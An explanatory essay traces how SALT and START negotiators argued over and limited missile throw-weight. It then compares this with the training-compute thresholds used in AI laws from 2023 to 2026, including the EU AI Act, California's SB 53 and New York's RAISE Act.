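# Missile throw-weight in SALT and START, and what it suggests about limiting AI by training compute

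## Throw-weight in the SALT negotiations, 1969 to 1979

Throw-weight is the mass that a ballistic missile can send toward its targets: the warheads in their casings, the device that releases and aims them, and the decoys. From the early 1970s until 1991, American and Soviet negotiators argued over whether throw-weight measured the threat from a missile force, and whether a treaty should cap it. They argued first in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which produced agreements in 1972 and 1979, and then in the talks that led to the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START).

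A similar argument is now under way about artificial intelligence. Some AI laws and proposed international agreements apply above a set amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Throw-weight and training compute are both proxies, which governments limit because they expect them to track the thing they worry about, which is harder to measure.

### What a missile carries

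A ballistic missile fires its engines for the first few minutes of flight and then coasts to its target. Ballistic missiles include land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can fly more than 5,500 kilometres, and submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). Each nuclear warhead sits in a reentry vehicle, a casing that protects it as it falls back through the atmosphere.

Early missiles carried one reentry vehicle, and some later ones scattered several around a single target. The multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle, or MIRV, changed the arms race by letting one missile strike several separate places. After the main engines stop, a small manoeuvring stage aims and releases the reentry vehicles one at a time, adjusting its course between releases. The United States put MIRVs on an ICBM, the Minuteman III, in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed in 1974.

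Engineers express accuracy as circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half of the warheads should land. Accuracy hardly matters against a city, but it matters a great deal against a missile silo, a shaft built to withstand enormous blast pressure. Analysts call the ability to destroy such protected targets hard-target capability.

The CIA's *US-USSR Offensive Strategic Force Balance* (1976, since declassified) called throw-weight the fundamental measure of the maximum payload a missile can deliver. A designer can use it for a few heavy warheads or many light ones, and can fit more into the same throw-weight with smaller guidance systems and tighter packaging.

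### SALT I counted launchers

The talks opened in Helsinki in the autumn of 1969. In May 1972 they produced a treaty limiting missile defences and a five-year Interim Agreement that froze the number of ballistic missile launchers, meaning silos on land and launch tubes on submarines. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* (1974) gave the limits as 1,054 ICBMs and 710 SLBMs for the United States, against 1,618 and 950 for the Soviet Union.

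Launchers were an attractive unit of account (the thing a treaty counts and limits) because each side could count the other's from space. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan's *The SALT Process* (1979) described how satellites photographed silos and submarines well enough to count them. Satellites could not see inside a missile's nose cone. The unequal launcher totals were also part of a trade. According to *SALT II*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history by the OSD Historical Office, the United States accepted a higher Soviet launcher count because it was ahead in warheads, MIRV technology and accuracy. The agreement did not limit any of these, or bombers.

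The number of launchers stayed the same while the number of warheads grew. A silo counted as one launcher whether its missile carried one warhead or, like the Minuteman III, three. By the mid-1970s the American ICBM force, still just over 1,000 missiles, held about 2,200 warheads, and the Soviet Union was adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008). William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, told the Senate in July 1979 that each side had added about 3,000 warheads since 1972.

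Missiles also grew larger. American negotiators thought they had stopped the Soviet Union from replacing light ICBMs with heavy ones, but Soviet engineers then fitted the much larger SS-19 into slightly enlarged SS-11 silos. Paul Nitze wrote in *The Strategic Balance Between Hope and Skepticism* (1974) that the new missile might have up to three times the throw-weight of the old one. When the State Department raised the matter, Soviet officials answered that nothing in the agreement prevented the change, and Moynihan wrote that this was true.

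### Throw-weight or warheads

Once a launcher no longer represented a fixed amount of force, each side of the American debate could choose a measure that suited it. Time reported in 1974 that Soviet missiles had up to 120 percent more throw-weight than American ones, while the United States had almost twice as many warheads on its missiles. Paul Doty, a Harvard professor, told the magazine that an American hawk would argue from throw-weight and a dove from warheads.

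Two years later the CIA found the same split across a longer list of measures. The Soviet Union led in delivery vehicles, missile throw-weight and the area it could devastate, while the United States led in missile reentry vehicles, total weapons and hard-target capability. Even the throw-weight lead depended on whether bombers were counted. Bombers have no throw-weight, so the CIA's analysts substituted the weight of an average bomb load, about 10 tonnes for the later B-52s. When they included bombers, the large Soviet advantage became a rough balance that had lasted since the early 1970s.

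The Pentagon wanted to limit throw-weight directly. In November 1972 the White House told the SALT delegation to seek equality in ICBM numbers and in overall throw-weight. James Schlesinger, who became defense secretary in 1973, held that equal numbers of launchers or warheads would not protect American silos if Soviet missiles stayed so much larger. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, cared more about what Moscow might accept. According to the OSD Historical Office, his ideal was 6.5 million pounds of throw-weight for each side, but he doubted that the chief negotiator could get it. The framework that President Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed on at Vladivostok in November 1974 did not equalize throw-weight. It set equal totals of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, 1,320 of them with MIRVs. According to a Federation of American Scientists history of the treaty,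 throw-weight ceilings were still in dispute when the delegations went back to work in 1975.

### Nitze's argument and Warnke's reply

Nitze, who had sat on the American delegation since Helsinki, made the most detailed case for throw-weight. In a 1974 article, he calculated how much a Soviet planner would need. If it took 2,000 pounds of throw-weight to be confident of a 95 percent chance of destroying one hardened target, attacking 1,200 such targets would take 2.4 million pounds. Blanketing 400,000 square miles of sky to catch escaping bombers, at 3,500 pounds for every 400 square miles, would take another 3.5 million. Barraging 100 patches of ocean where submarines might be, at 15,000 pounds each, would take 1.5 million more.

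The total is 7.4 million pounds. Nitze expected Soviet missile throw-weight to exceed 10 million pounds and perhaps reach 15 million, and he concluded that about half could stay in reserve. That is true at 15 million pounds, but at 10 million only about a quarter would be left. He warned that the inputs were illustrative and not necessarily close to the real values, which were secret.

Nitze's argument depended on the missiles the Soviet Union would hold in reserve after a first strike. In a January 1976 article in *Foreign Affairs*, he developed what officials came to call the Nitze scenario, described in *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*. In this scenario, the Soviet Union destroys American ICBMs but spares American cities. The president still has submarines and bombers, but if he used them against Soviet cities, the Soviet reserve would destroy American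 cities, so he gives in. Nitze did not think such an attack was likely, but he worried that Soviet leaders who believed in this outcome would take more risks in ordinary crises, expecting Washington to back down. Analysts called the throw-weight each side would have left after a first strike "residual potential", and US intelligence adopted measures of this kind around 1976 and 1977.

Nitze applied this view to launcher cuts in a March 1977 letter to President Carter. He wrote that having fewer launchers would raise the danger of nuclear war unless the treaty also brought Soviet throw-weight down substantially, toward parity. His reasoning was presumably that if both sides give up the same number of silos, the side with larger missiles keeps more warheads for each of the other side's remaining silos.

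Accuracy mattered greatly to the threat Nitze described, but in 1974 he had called it "inherently unverifiable". Limiting payload could reduce some of the same threat. He imagined both sides scrapping their ICBMs for thousands of small ones with no more than 200 pounds of throw-weight each. No such missile could carry enough yield, with enough accuracy, to destroy more than one silo, so an attacker would use at least as many missiles as it destroyed. He did not expect Moscow to agree to that, and instead proposed roughly equal ceilings on the throw-weight of MIRVed missiles and on all missile throw-weight, with an allowance for bombers, followed by reductions.

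Paul Warnke, Carter's chief SALT II negotiator until the autumn of 1978, replied in a May 1979 interview with the journalist Walter Pincus that critics had fixed on throw-weight and neglected the rest of the balance. He argued that an attack on American ICBMs would use up a large part of the Soviet missile force and still leave American submarines and bombers able to retaliate, and that no sane leader would bet on the United States failing to respond. In his view, throw-weight was militarily valuable because it let a missile carry more warheads. The largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, could carry thirty to forty, but SALT II would limit it to ten. Warnke thought this cap dealt with the danger of the extra throw-weight, since a warhead's size mattered much less than how close it landed to its target.

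Soviet archives support Warnke's number. Podvig found that Soviet planners had considered a version of the SS-18 with as many as 38 warheads before SALT II ruled it out. It is less clear that the treaty stopped this version, since Podvig thinks the designers may have recognised that it was impractical. Nitze made a similar argument in June 1979, when he told Secretary of State Cyrus Vance that the limit of ten warheads was not useful because the Soviet Union probably would not load that many before the treaty expired at the end of 1985.

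Much of the dispute was about how leaders would behave. *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* (Leitenberg 1985) breaks Nitze's position into three steps: a Soviet strike has to succeed, the president has to be too frightened of the Soviet reserve to retaliate, and the expectation of both has to give Moscow leverage before anyone fires. Warnke, the physicist Richard Garwin and others denied that the strike would work and said that Soviet leaders would have to expect retaliation even if it did. Throw-weight totals help in judging whether the strike would succeed and how large the reserve would be, but they and warhead counts are poor evidence about what a president would do next.

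### What SALT II did with throw-weight

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979) still set its main limits on the number of launchers, now counted together with bombers. Each side was allowed 2,400, falling to 2,250 from January 1981, with lower limits inside that total, such as 820 launchers for MIRVed ICBMs. The negotiators used throw-weight separately, to sort missiles into types and to stop individual missiles from getting bigger.

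The treaty defines an ICBM's throw-weight as the combined weight of its reentry vehicles, the mechanisms that release and target them, and its penetration aids (such as decoys) with their release devices. The definition excludes certain release and targeting devices that can add more than 1,000 metres per second to a reentry vehicle's speed, which makes them more like another rocket stage than payload.

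SALT II defined a heavy ICBM as one with a greater throw-weight or launch-weight (the weight of the fully loaded missile at launch) than the heaviest light ICBM that either side had deployed at signature. That was the SS-19, which had escaped SALT I's limits on heavy missiles and still counted as light. Neither side could convert light ICBM launchers into heavy ones or start building additional fixed launchers, so the Soviet Union kept about 300 modern heavy missiles and the United States had none. The treaty also barred both sides from developing, testing or deploying any ICBM with a greater launch-weight or throw-weight than the SS-18, the heaviest in service.

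Each side could introduce one new type of ICBM, which had to be light. A missile counted as new if it had a different number of stages or a different kind of propellant from those already tested, or if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 percent. A decrease of more than 5 percent did not make a missile new if it came from loading fewer reentry vehicles or decoys. Warnke told Pincus that the aim was to limit large changes that the other side could verify. These did not include better guidance, and he expected both countries to keep making their missiles more accurate.

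The treaty capped the number of reentry vehicles on each existing type of ICBM at the most its owner had already flight-tested on it: ten for the SS-18, six for the SS-19, four for the smaller SS-17 and seven for the Minuteman III, though the United States said it would not go above three. The one new type of ICBM could carry up to ten, and SLBMs up to fourteen. The treaty also barred reentry vehicles lighter than the lightest already tested on a given type of MIRVed missile. Without that rule, a side could have prepared lighter warheads and then quickly exceeded the limits by fitting more of them on each missile, which arms controllers call breakout.

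SALT II set no ceiling on total throw-weight. The "ceilings on the launch-weight and throw-weight" listed in the Federation of American Scientists' summary apply to individual missiles. Nitze regarded the lack of a total limit as the treaty's critical failing, and the first such limit came with START I in 1991. The Senate never approved SALT II. Carter asked it to delay consideration in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments said they would observe the terms anyway, but President Reagan abandoned that policy in 1986.

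### Accuracy, which throw-weight leaves out

The CIA's measure of hard-target capability was the K factor. For one warhead with yield Y in megatons and CEP in kilometres, it is:

K = Y^(2/3) / CEP^2

The area that a blast of given pressure covers grows with the two-thirds power of yield, and the area over which warheads scatter grows with the square of CEP. K compares the two. Doubling the yield multiplies K by about 1.6, while halving the CEP multiplies it by 4. To get that fourfold gain from yield alone, a designer would need a warhead eight times as powerful. (The CIA measured CEP in nautical miles, which makes its values 3.43 times as large as those below.)

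Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, took Soviet figures from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on the defence industry. The figures track the SS-18, which its makers called the R-36M, through three versions.

| Version | Entered service | Warhead yield (Mt) | CEP (km) | K per warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-36M | 1974 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 1.1 |
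| R-36MUTTH | 1979 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 4.6 |
| R-36M2 | 1988 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 17.8 |

K per warhead rose about sixteenfold in fourteen years. Doubling the yield explains a factor of 1.6, and better accuracy explains the remaining factor of 10. The 0.4-megaton row is simplified, because most R-36Ms carried eight warheads, four of which had a yield of one megaton. The total K of all the warheads on a missile is about 13 for that version, 46 for the R-36MUTTH with its ten warheads, and 178 for the R-36M2.

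Podvig writes that the R-36MUTTH upgrade went mostly into guidance and the stage that releases the warheads, and left missile frames "almost unaffected". On some missiles, crews replaced only the warhead section, in the silo. Throw-weight may still have changed over the same period, because it includes the releasing stage and Podvig's tables do not list it. But most of the gain came from accuracy, which throw-weight does not measure. Pentagon officials had anticipated this in 1972, when they argued that precise guidance would remove the need for high-yield warheads and, eventually, for large throw-weight.

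American intelligence also overestimated the missiles' accuracy. Its analysts gave the R-36MUTTH generation a CEP of 220 to 280 metres, while Soviet planners estimated 350 to 400 from their own flight tests. For a 0.5-megaton warhead, the American estimate implies a K of between 8 and 13, compared with 4.6 in the table. A National Intelligence Estimate for 1981 stated that Soviet ICBMs could already expect to destroy 75 to 80 percent of Minuteman silos by using two warheads against each. When Podvig reran the calculation with the archival figures, the Soviet force barely reached that capability in 1991.

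His simple model assumes that 85 percent of missiles work and that no warhead disables the next one to arrive. He notes that simple models tend, if anything, to understate what an attacker could do. But with the intelligence agencies' inputs, his model reproduces their results, so the gap comes from the data. The Soviet tests covered about 6,300 kilometres, but Soviet and American ICBM bases are 8,000 to 9,000 kilometres apart, and accuracy over the full distance was probably worse.

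An error of this kind affects any argument from throw-weight, because a figure like Nitze's 2,000 pounds per silo assumes a particular accuracy. If the true CEP is 50 percent larger than assumed, a warhead needs more than three times the yield to keep the same K, and a given throw-weight threatens far fewer silos.

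## The dispute over what START should count, and the 1991 limit

Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 wanting a treaty that would reduce missile forces, and his officials had to decide what it should reduce. He discussed the question with his National Security Council on 21 April 1982. The account below follows the *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the State Department's documentary history.

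### Six candidates

Richard Burt of the State Department, who chaired the interagency group on START, presented six possible units of account: ballistic missile warheads, launchers, missile throw-weight, warhead weight, bombers, and the weapons bombers carry. The group's criteria were that the unit be easy to understand, deal with the important asymmetries (especially heavy missiles), be tough but plausible, protect allied interests, fit the parallel talks on intermediate-range missiles, and give negotiators a flexible and durable framework. Verifiability was on a separate list of aims for the American position as a whole.

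Burt then showed the balance.

| Measure, 1982 | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads on deployed missiles | 7,500 | 7,100 |
| Missile warheads under SALT counting rules | 8,800 | 9,500 |
| Delivery vehicles | 2,763 | 1,944 |
| Missile throw-weight (million kg) | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| Bombers, including the Soviet Backfire | 415 | 347 |

He gave no figures for warhead weight and said only that the United States led in bomber weapons. The counting rule alone could change which side was ahead in warheads. The Soviet lead in throw-weight was large, and American planners could remove it only by building much bigger missiles or getting Moscow to give up a great many of its own.

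Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, wanted START to count throw-weight, which he called "the overall measure of effectiveness". He said that SALT's emphasis on launchers had permitted an enormous Soviet build-up, and that a warhead count left out accuracy, yield and hard-target capability. Throw-weight also leaves out accuracy, but it reflects yield better than a warhead count does, because a heavier warhead can usually have a higher yield. William Schneider of the budget office added that a treaty built on warhead counts would not satisfy the senators who had criticized SALT II.

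Reagan asked whether warheads would be hard to verify. Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, replied that throw-weight and accuracy would be the hardest things to verify. His department proposed to limit throw-weight indirectly, by cutting heavy missiles and ICBM warheads, while Weinberger's wanted to bring Soviet throw-weight down to the American level. Eugene Rostow, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, preferred a limit on the weight of warheads, though he said his agency was not committed to it. William Casey, the CIA director, thought that security needs should determine the choice, and that his analysts could then work out what they would have to monitor.

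General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that existing war plans called for 13,000 to 15,000 strategic weapons, while the United States had about 9,000. Whatever unit the treaty counted, the Chiefs could not easily promise that a much smaller force would be enough.

### Warheads first, throw-weight later

Reagan settled the matter on 14 May by dividing the proposal into two phases. Under the White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 33* (1982), the United States would first seek equal limits of 850 deployed missiles and 5,000 ballistic missile warheads, with no more than half of the warheads on ICBMs. In the second phase, it would seek equal limits on throw-weight, below the current American level. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that the two phases resulted from bargaining between departments, and that the Defense Department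 and the Joint Chiefs seemed to have favoured throw-weight as the main measure for the limits.

The first phase also had a secret throw-weight target. Reagan's directive set a goal of using the other limits to bring the Soviet total below 2.5 million kilograms, about half its level at the time. American negotiators were to tell the Soviets that the United States expected a significant fall in throw-weight, without giving the number or demanding a direct limit.

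In July, Reagan approved indirect limits meant to reduce Soviet throw-weight. The White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 44* (1982) allowed each side 210 heavy and medium ICBMs, of which 110 could be heavy, and banned new types of heavy missile. It also limited reentry vehicles on new missiles to about 200 kilograms. These limits avoided Haig's difficulty because satellites could count big missiles in silos, and cutting their number would lower Soviet throw-weight without anyone having to measure it.

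### The argument over a direct limit

Within a year, officials disagreed about whether to keep the phases separate. Clark sent Reagan an interagency paper for a meeting on 25 January (*Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, 1983). Weinberger's office and Edward Rowny, the chief negotiator, wanted to merge the phases and immediately propose a direct throw-weight limit of about 1.8 million kilograms. The State Department wanted to keep the phases separate. Everyone accepted equal throw-weight below the American level as the eventual goal.

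Much of the case for merging the phases was about bargaining. Moscow wanted limits on cruise missiles, which the Americans had also put off to the second phase. Supporters of merging argued that if Washington began discussing cruise missiles without asking for throw-weight limits in return, the Soviets would accept the concession and give nothing back. They compared this to 1972, when the United States agreed to limit missile defences before securing real limits on offensive missiles.

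Supporters of a direct limit also had a technical argument. The United States was considering closely spaced basing for the MX, its new ICBM, with silos so near each other that the first nuclear explosions would disable the warheads arriving behind them. Supporters wrote that only throw-weight captured the Soviet ability to adapt missiles to threaten such a base. They did not explain why, but a warhead count describes only the present load, and a missile with payload to spare could later carry a different one, such as fewer and larger warheads or warheads built to survive nearby explosions.

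The State Department's side answered that throw-weight was "a factor of declining importance as a measure of strategic power". Missiles were becoming more accurate, and designers were getting more explosive yield from each kilogram of warhead, so a missile could do the same damage with less throw-weight. The paper put the Soviet advantage in throw-weight at 250 percent, but noted that nobody thought the Soviet Union was two and a half times stronger. (Burt's figures give a Soviet total about 2.7 times the American one, so "250 percent" must mean the ratio, not the size of the lead.) The paper added that throw-weight was harder to verify than missiles and warheads, difficult to define and count, and poorly understood by all but a few specialists. Critics would suspect that a demand for Moscow to cut its total by 65 percent, while Washington cut little or nothing, was meant to be refused.

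These two technical arguments are compatible. The State Department was right that total throw-weight was a poor measure of a force's strength in 1983. Weinberger's office was concerned with what the force could become, and unused payload does matter for that, especially if a treaty limits the number of warheads and one side might later break it. Better accuracy can add to this concern, because if a smaller warhead can destroy a silo, a large missile can carry more of them.

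The same paper includes American officials' description of the Soviet position. The Soviet Union had proposed a ban on deploying cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres. It complained that the American offer was not "comprehensive", because it dealt with American concerns and left Soviet ones to a second phase that might never come. It also wanted a single total for warheads that included bomber weapons, and freedom to trade bombers for missiles within an overall limit. Because this summary was written by American officials for their president, it is better evidence of what the Soviet delegation asked for than of its reasons. But the Soviet Union had an obvious reason to resist a direct limit on throw-weight, the measure on which it was furthest ahead.

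Reagan kept the phases. *National Security Decision Directive 78*, also in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, allowed his delegation to discuss throw-weight and cruise missiles but not negotiate over them, and to discuss cruise missiles in no more detail than throw-weight. The directive also contained a lasting rule for counting throw-weight. An existing type of missile would count at the greatest throw-weight it had shown in any flight test. A new type would count at that figure or at its calculated potential over a reference distance, whichever was larger. Without the calculated figure, a side could test a new missile with a light load, declare a low throw-weight, and keep the extra capacity for later.

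### The START I cap

President George Bush and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed START I in Moscow on 31 July 1991. Its negotiators had not chosen a single unit of account. According to the State Department's text of the *START Treaty*, each side could have, seven years after the treaty took effect, no more than:

- 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, including 154 heavy ICBMs
- 6,000 warheads, of which 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles and 1,540 on heavy ICBMs
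- 3,600 tonnes of throw-weight on deployed ICBMs and SLBMs

The two governments declared their holdings as of 1 September 1990 in a data memorandum attached to the treaty. The official American commentary, available as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, gives total throw-weight as 6,626.3 tonnes for the Soviet Union and 2,361.3 for the United States. Comparing these totals with the 1982 figures of 5.1 and 1.9 million kilograms does not reliably measure growth, because the earlier figures were American estimates made before the two sides had agreed what throw-weight included.

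The cap required the Soviet Union to cut its declared total by 46 percent. The United States did not have to cut anything and could have added more than 1,200 tonnes. Reagan had made an equal ceiling a goal in 1982, and the United States got one, but it was well above the US level instead of just below it.

It is hard to say how much the cap added to the other limits. The treaty required the Soviet Union to remove 48 percent of its accountable missile warheads and half of its 308 heavy ICBMs, at a rate of at least 22 a year. Those cuts alone would have removed a good deal of throw-weight. Unlike the limits on warheads and delivery vehicles, the cap had no intermediate stages and applied only at the end of the seven years. Its main use was probably to stop either side from meeting the warhead limit with a few very large missiles, each able to carry more warheads later.

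### How the treaty measured throw-weight

The State Department's *Protocol on ICBM and SLBM Throw-weight* is only three pages long, but nearly every paragraph blocks a way to cheat or settles a complaint. The American commentary, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Throw-weight Protocol*, explains most of the reasons for these provisions.

Each type of missile has one "accountable" throw-weight. For types already in service, this is the greatest throw-weight that any missile of the type has reached in a flight test. A single heavier test therefore raises the figure for every missile of that type, so a side cannot test heavy loads while declaring light ones.

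That rule would undercount a new missile if its owner tested it below its full capacity. So a new type must count for at least the maximum throw-weight it could deliver to 11,000 kilometres for an ICBM, or 9,500 kilometres for an SLBM. The country that builds the missile calculates this with its own methods, under shared assumptions. It must treat the Earth as a sphere that does not rotate, ignore air resistance on the falling reentry vehicle, and assume full fuel tanks. It may assume that at most 1 percent of the propellant is left over in a solid-fuel stage, or 2 percent in a liquid-fuel one. The fuel assumptions guard against deliberate undercounting, since a missile that starts with less fuel, or leaves more of it unburned, would appear to lift less.

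The first seven flight tests of a new type normally do not count. The Soviet side had asked for this because early designs change, and because its engineers loaded early test missiles with extra measuring equipment and flew them over shorter distances. A missile might then show a throw-weight that the deployed version could never match. An early test does count, however, if its throw-weight exceeds the highest figure from later tests before deployment by more than 20 percent or 250 kilograms, whichever is less. If the later tests reached 3,000 kilograms, an early test at 3,200 would make no difference, but one at 3,300 would set the accountable figure. Without this exception, a side could have tested a much heavier payload in the first seven flights without raising the missile's accountable throw-weight.

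The negotiators also had to decide when a piece of the missile becomes payload. If they had counted only what separates after the last main engine shuts down, a tester could have dropped a heavy weight a moment earlier. The weight would have flown nearly as far as a warhead and shown how the missile performed with a bigger load, without appearing in the total. Later, the owner could have swapped the dead weight for warheads without a long test programme. The treaty therefore counts anything that separates from the final stage after it comes within 1,000 metres per second of its speed at engine shutdown, or at the first release of a reentry vehicle or decoy if that comes sooner. An object that falls away earlier is moving too slowly to reach a militarily useful distance. (The same figure in SALT II's definition served a different purpose.)

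START does not count the front section shroud, the cover that protects the payload during ascent through the atmosphere. Soviet negotiators insisted on this, arguing that a shroud is not useful military payload. The American commentary acknowledges that a side might fly heavy shrouds to confirm that a missile could lift more, so here the negotiators knowingly left a gap.

After the treaty took effect, the accountable throw-weight of an existing missile type could rise by no more than 21 percent above its initial value. The treaty fixed the number of warheads counted for each existing type, and the 21 percent limit kept a side from steadily enlarging a missile until it had room for many more. For the SS-18, the largest existing type, the two sides allowed no change in the recorded throw-weight or warhead number, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis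 of the Memorandum of Understanding*.

The treaty also used throw-weight to set a minimum warhead count for many new missiles. The minimum was 40 percent of a new type's accountable throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on it, rounded down. A missile with 4,100 kilograms of throw-weight and 200-kilogram reentry vehicles would give 8.2, so it would count as carrying at least eight warheads, even if its owner had only tested it with three. This rule used throw-weight to measure what a missile could carry later, as Weinberger's office had wanted in 1983.

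The treaty partly addressed Haig's worry about verification. Each side would check the other's figures with its own satellites, radars and other sensors, known in the treaty as national technical means. A country had to announce two flight tests of each new type in advance, at least 30 days apart, so that the other side could get its equipment into position. A separate protocol covered telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios back during a test. If the two sides disagreed about a figure, the owner's figure stood until a joint commission settled it, so a dispute could not hold up a deployment.

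### The SS-N-23

Two days before the signing, one disagreement remained, over how to count the throw-weight of the Soviet SS-N-23, a submarine-launched missile. On most missiles, a separate manoeuvring stage releases the reentry vehicles and counts as payload. American negotiators believed that the SS-N-23 used its final rocket stage to release them instead. They had negotiated a special method for this design, which counts the whole final stage, including the fuel still in it when the first reentry vehicle or decoy is released. This method would presumably have given the SS-N-23 a higher throw-weight.

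Late in the talks, after most of the wording was settled, the Soviet side declared that it had no missiles of this kind. It gave the SS-N-23 a throw-weight of 2,800 kilograms, calculated by the ordinary method. In statements collected in the Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Statements* (1991), the United States said it still thought the special method was right but would accept the Soviet figure for this missile. It reserved the right to challenge similar designs in future. The Soviet delegation replied that there were no grounds for doing so.

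The negotiators had written a careful rule for one missile, but the country that owned the missile said the rule did not apply to it. State Department officials had warned in 1983 that throw-weight was hard to define and count, and they were right about this missile. The Americans signed anyway, which suggests that they did not think the difference was worth losing the treaty over.

### After 1991

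START I took effect on 5 December 1994, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Strategic Forces* (1997), so the throw-weight cap applied from December 2001. By then Russia had taken on the Soviet Union's obligations as a nuclear power. Neither side ended up close to the limit. The *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2009) lists 2,301.8 tonnes for Russia and 1,717.3 for the United States at the start of 2009. Russia's total was then 1.3 times the American one, whereas the Soviet total had been 2.8 times as large in 1990.

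Later negotiators did not renew the cap. START II, which the two countries signed in January 1993, set lower limits on warheads but no new ceiling on throw-weight. It never took effect, and START I's cap stayed in force until that treaty expired in December 2009.

New START, signed in April 2010, dropped throw-weight. Russia's shrinking lead in throw-weight may help explain why Washington no longer pressed for a limit it had sought throughout the START talks. The State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2012) gives three figures for each country: deployed missiles and bombers, the warheads counted on them, and all launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*, the treaty took effect in February 2011, and the two governments extended it for five years in February 2021. It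 expired in February 2026.

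## Compute thresholds in AI laws and treaty proposals, 2023 to 2026

Governments began writing rules for the most capable AI models in 2023, and like the START negotiators, they had to decide what to count. Several chose training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication.

### Estimating training compute

A language model contains a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text, and a program adjusts the parameters to make the errors smaller. Each prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. That gives the usual estimate:

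Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak of 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 10,000 H100s would finish the training run in the example above in about two weeks.

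### Why lawmakers chose compute

Much of the appeal of compute thresholds was that they can apply before anyone can test a model. A developer has to arrange its chips before training starts, so it knows roughly how much compute a model will take, but not what the finished model will be able to do. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, a model's prediction errors fall fairly smoothly as compute rises, but its practical abilities can jump. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance rose sharply.

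Compute also depends on physical equipment. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that large training runs are hard to hide because they often need thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. A government can deny someone access to chips much more easily than to data, algorithms or trained models, which people can copy.

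Very few companies make the chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has around 90 percent of the market for the most advanced processors inside them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. These details come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which adds that China has an emerging supply chain of its own.

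A high threshold also exempts most developers, since universities and small companies cannot afford the largest training runs. The law journal article recommends using the threshold to select models for closer scrutiny, because compute does not measure how harmful a model is.

### Thresholds in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set the first compute threshold to take effect. It required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025.

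The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, sets a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The company that provides the model must then evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training ends. The provider can contest the presumption with evidence that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot avoid the classification by citing its safety measures. The Commission can also designate a model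 below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

These duties have applied since August 2025, although providers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed its rules for high-risk systems, but the rules for general-purpose models are in force, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

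Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that the 10^25 figure dates from 2023 and that France and Germany have pressed the Commission to raise it to ease the burden on local firms. The Commission can do this by itself, without a new law. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to a change and observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months.

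California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That bill used the same compute threshold but also required that the compute had cost more than $100 million. The final version instead follows California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the law gives the state's financial regulator broad power to write and enforce rules.

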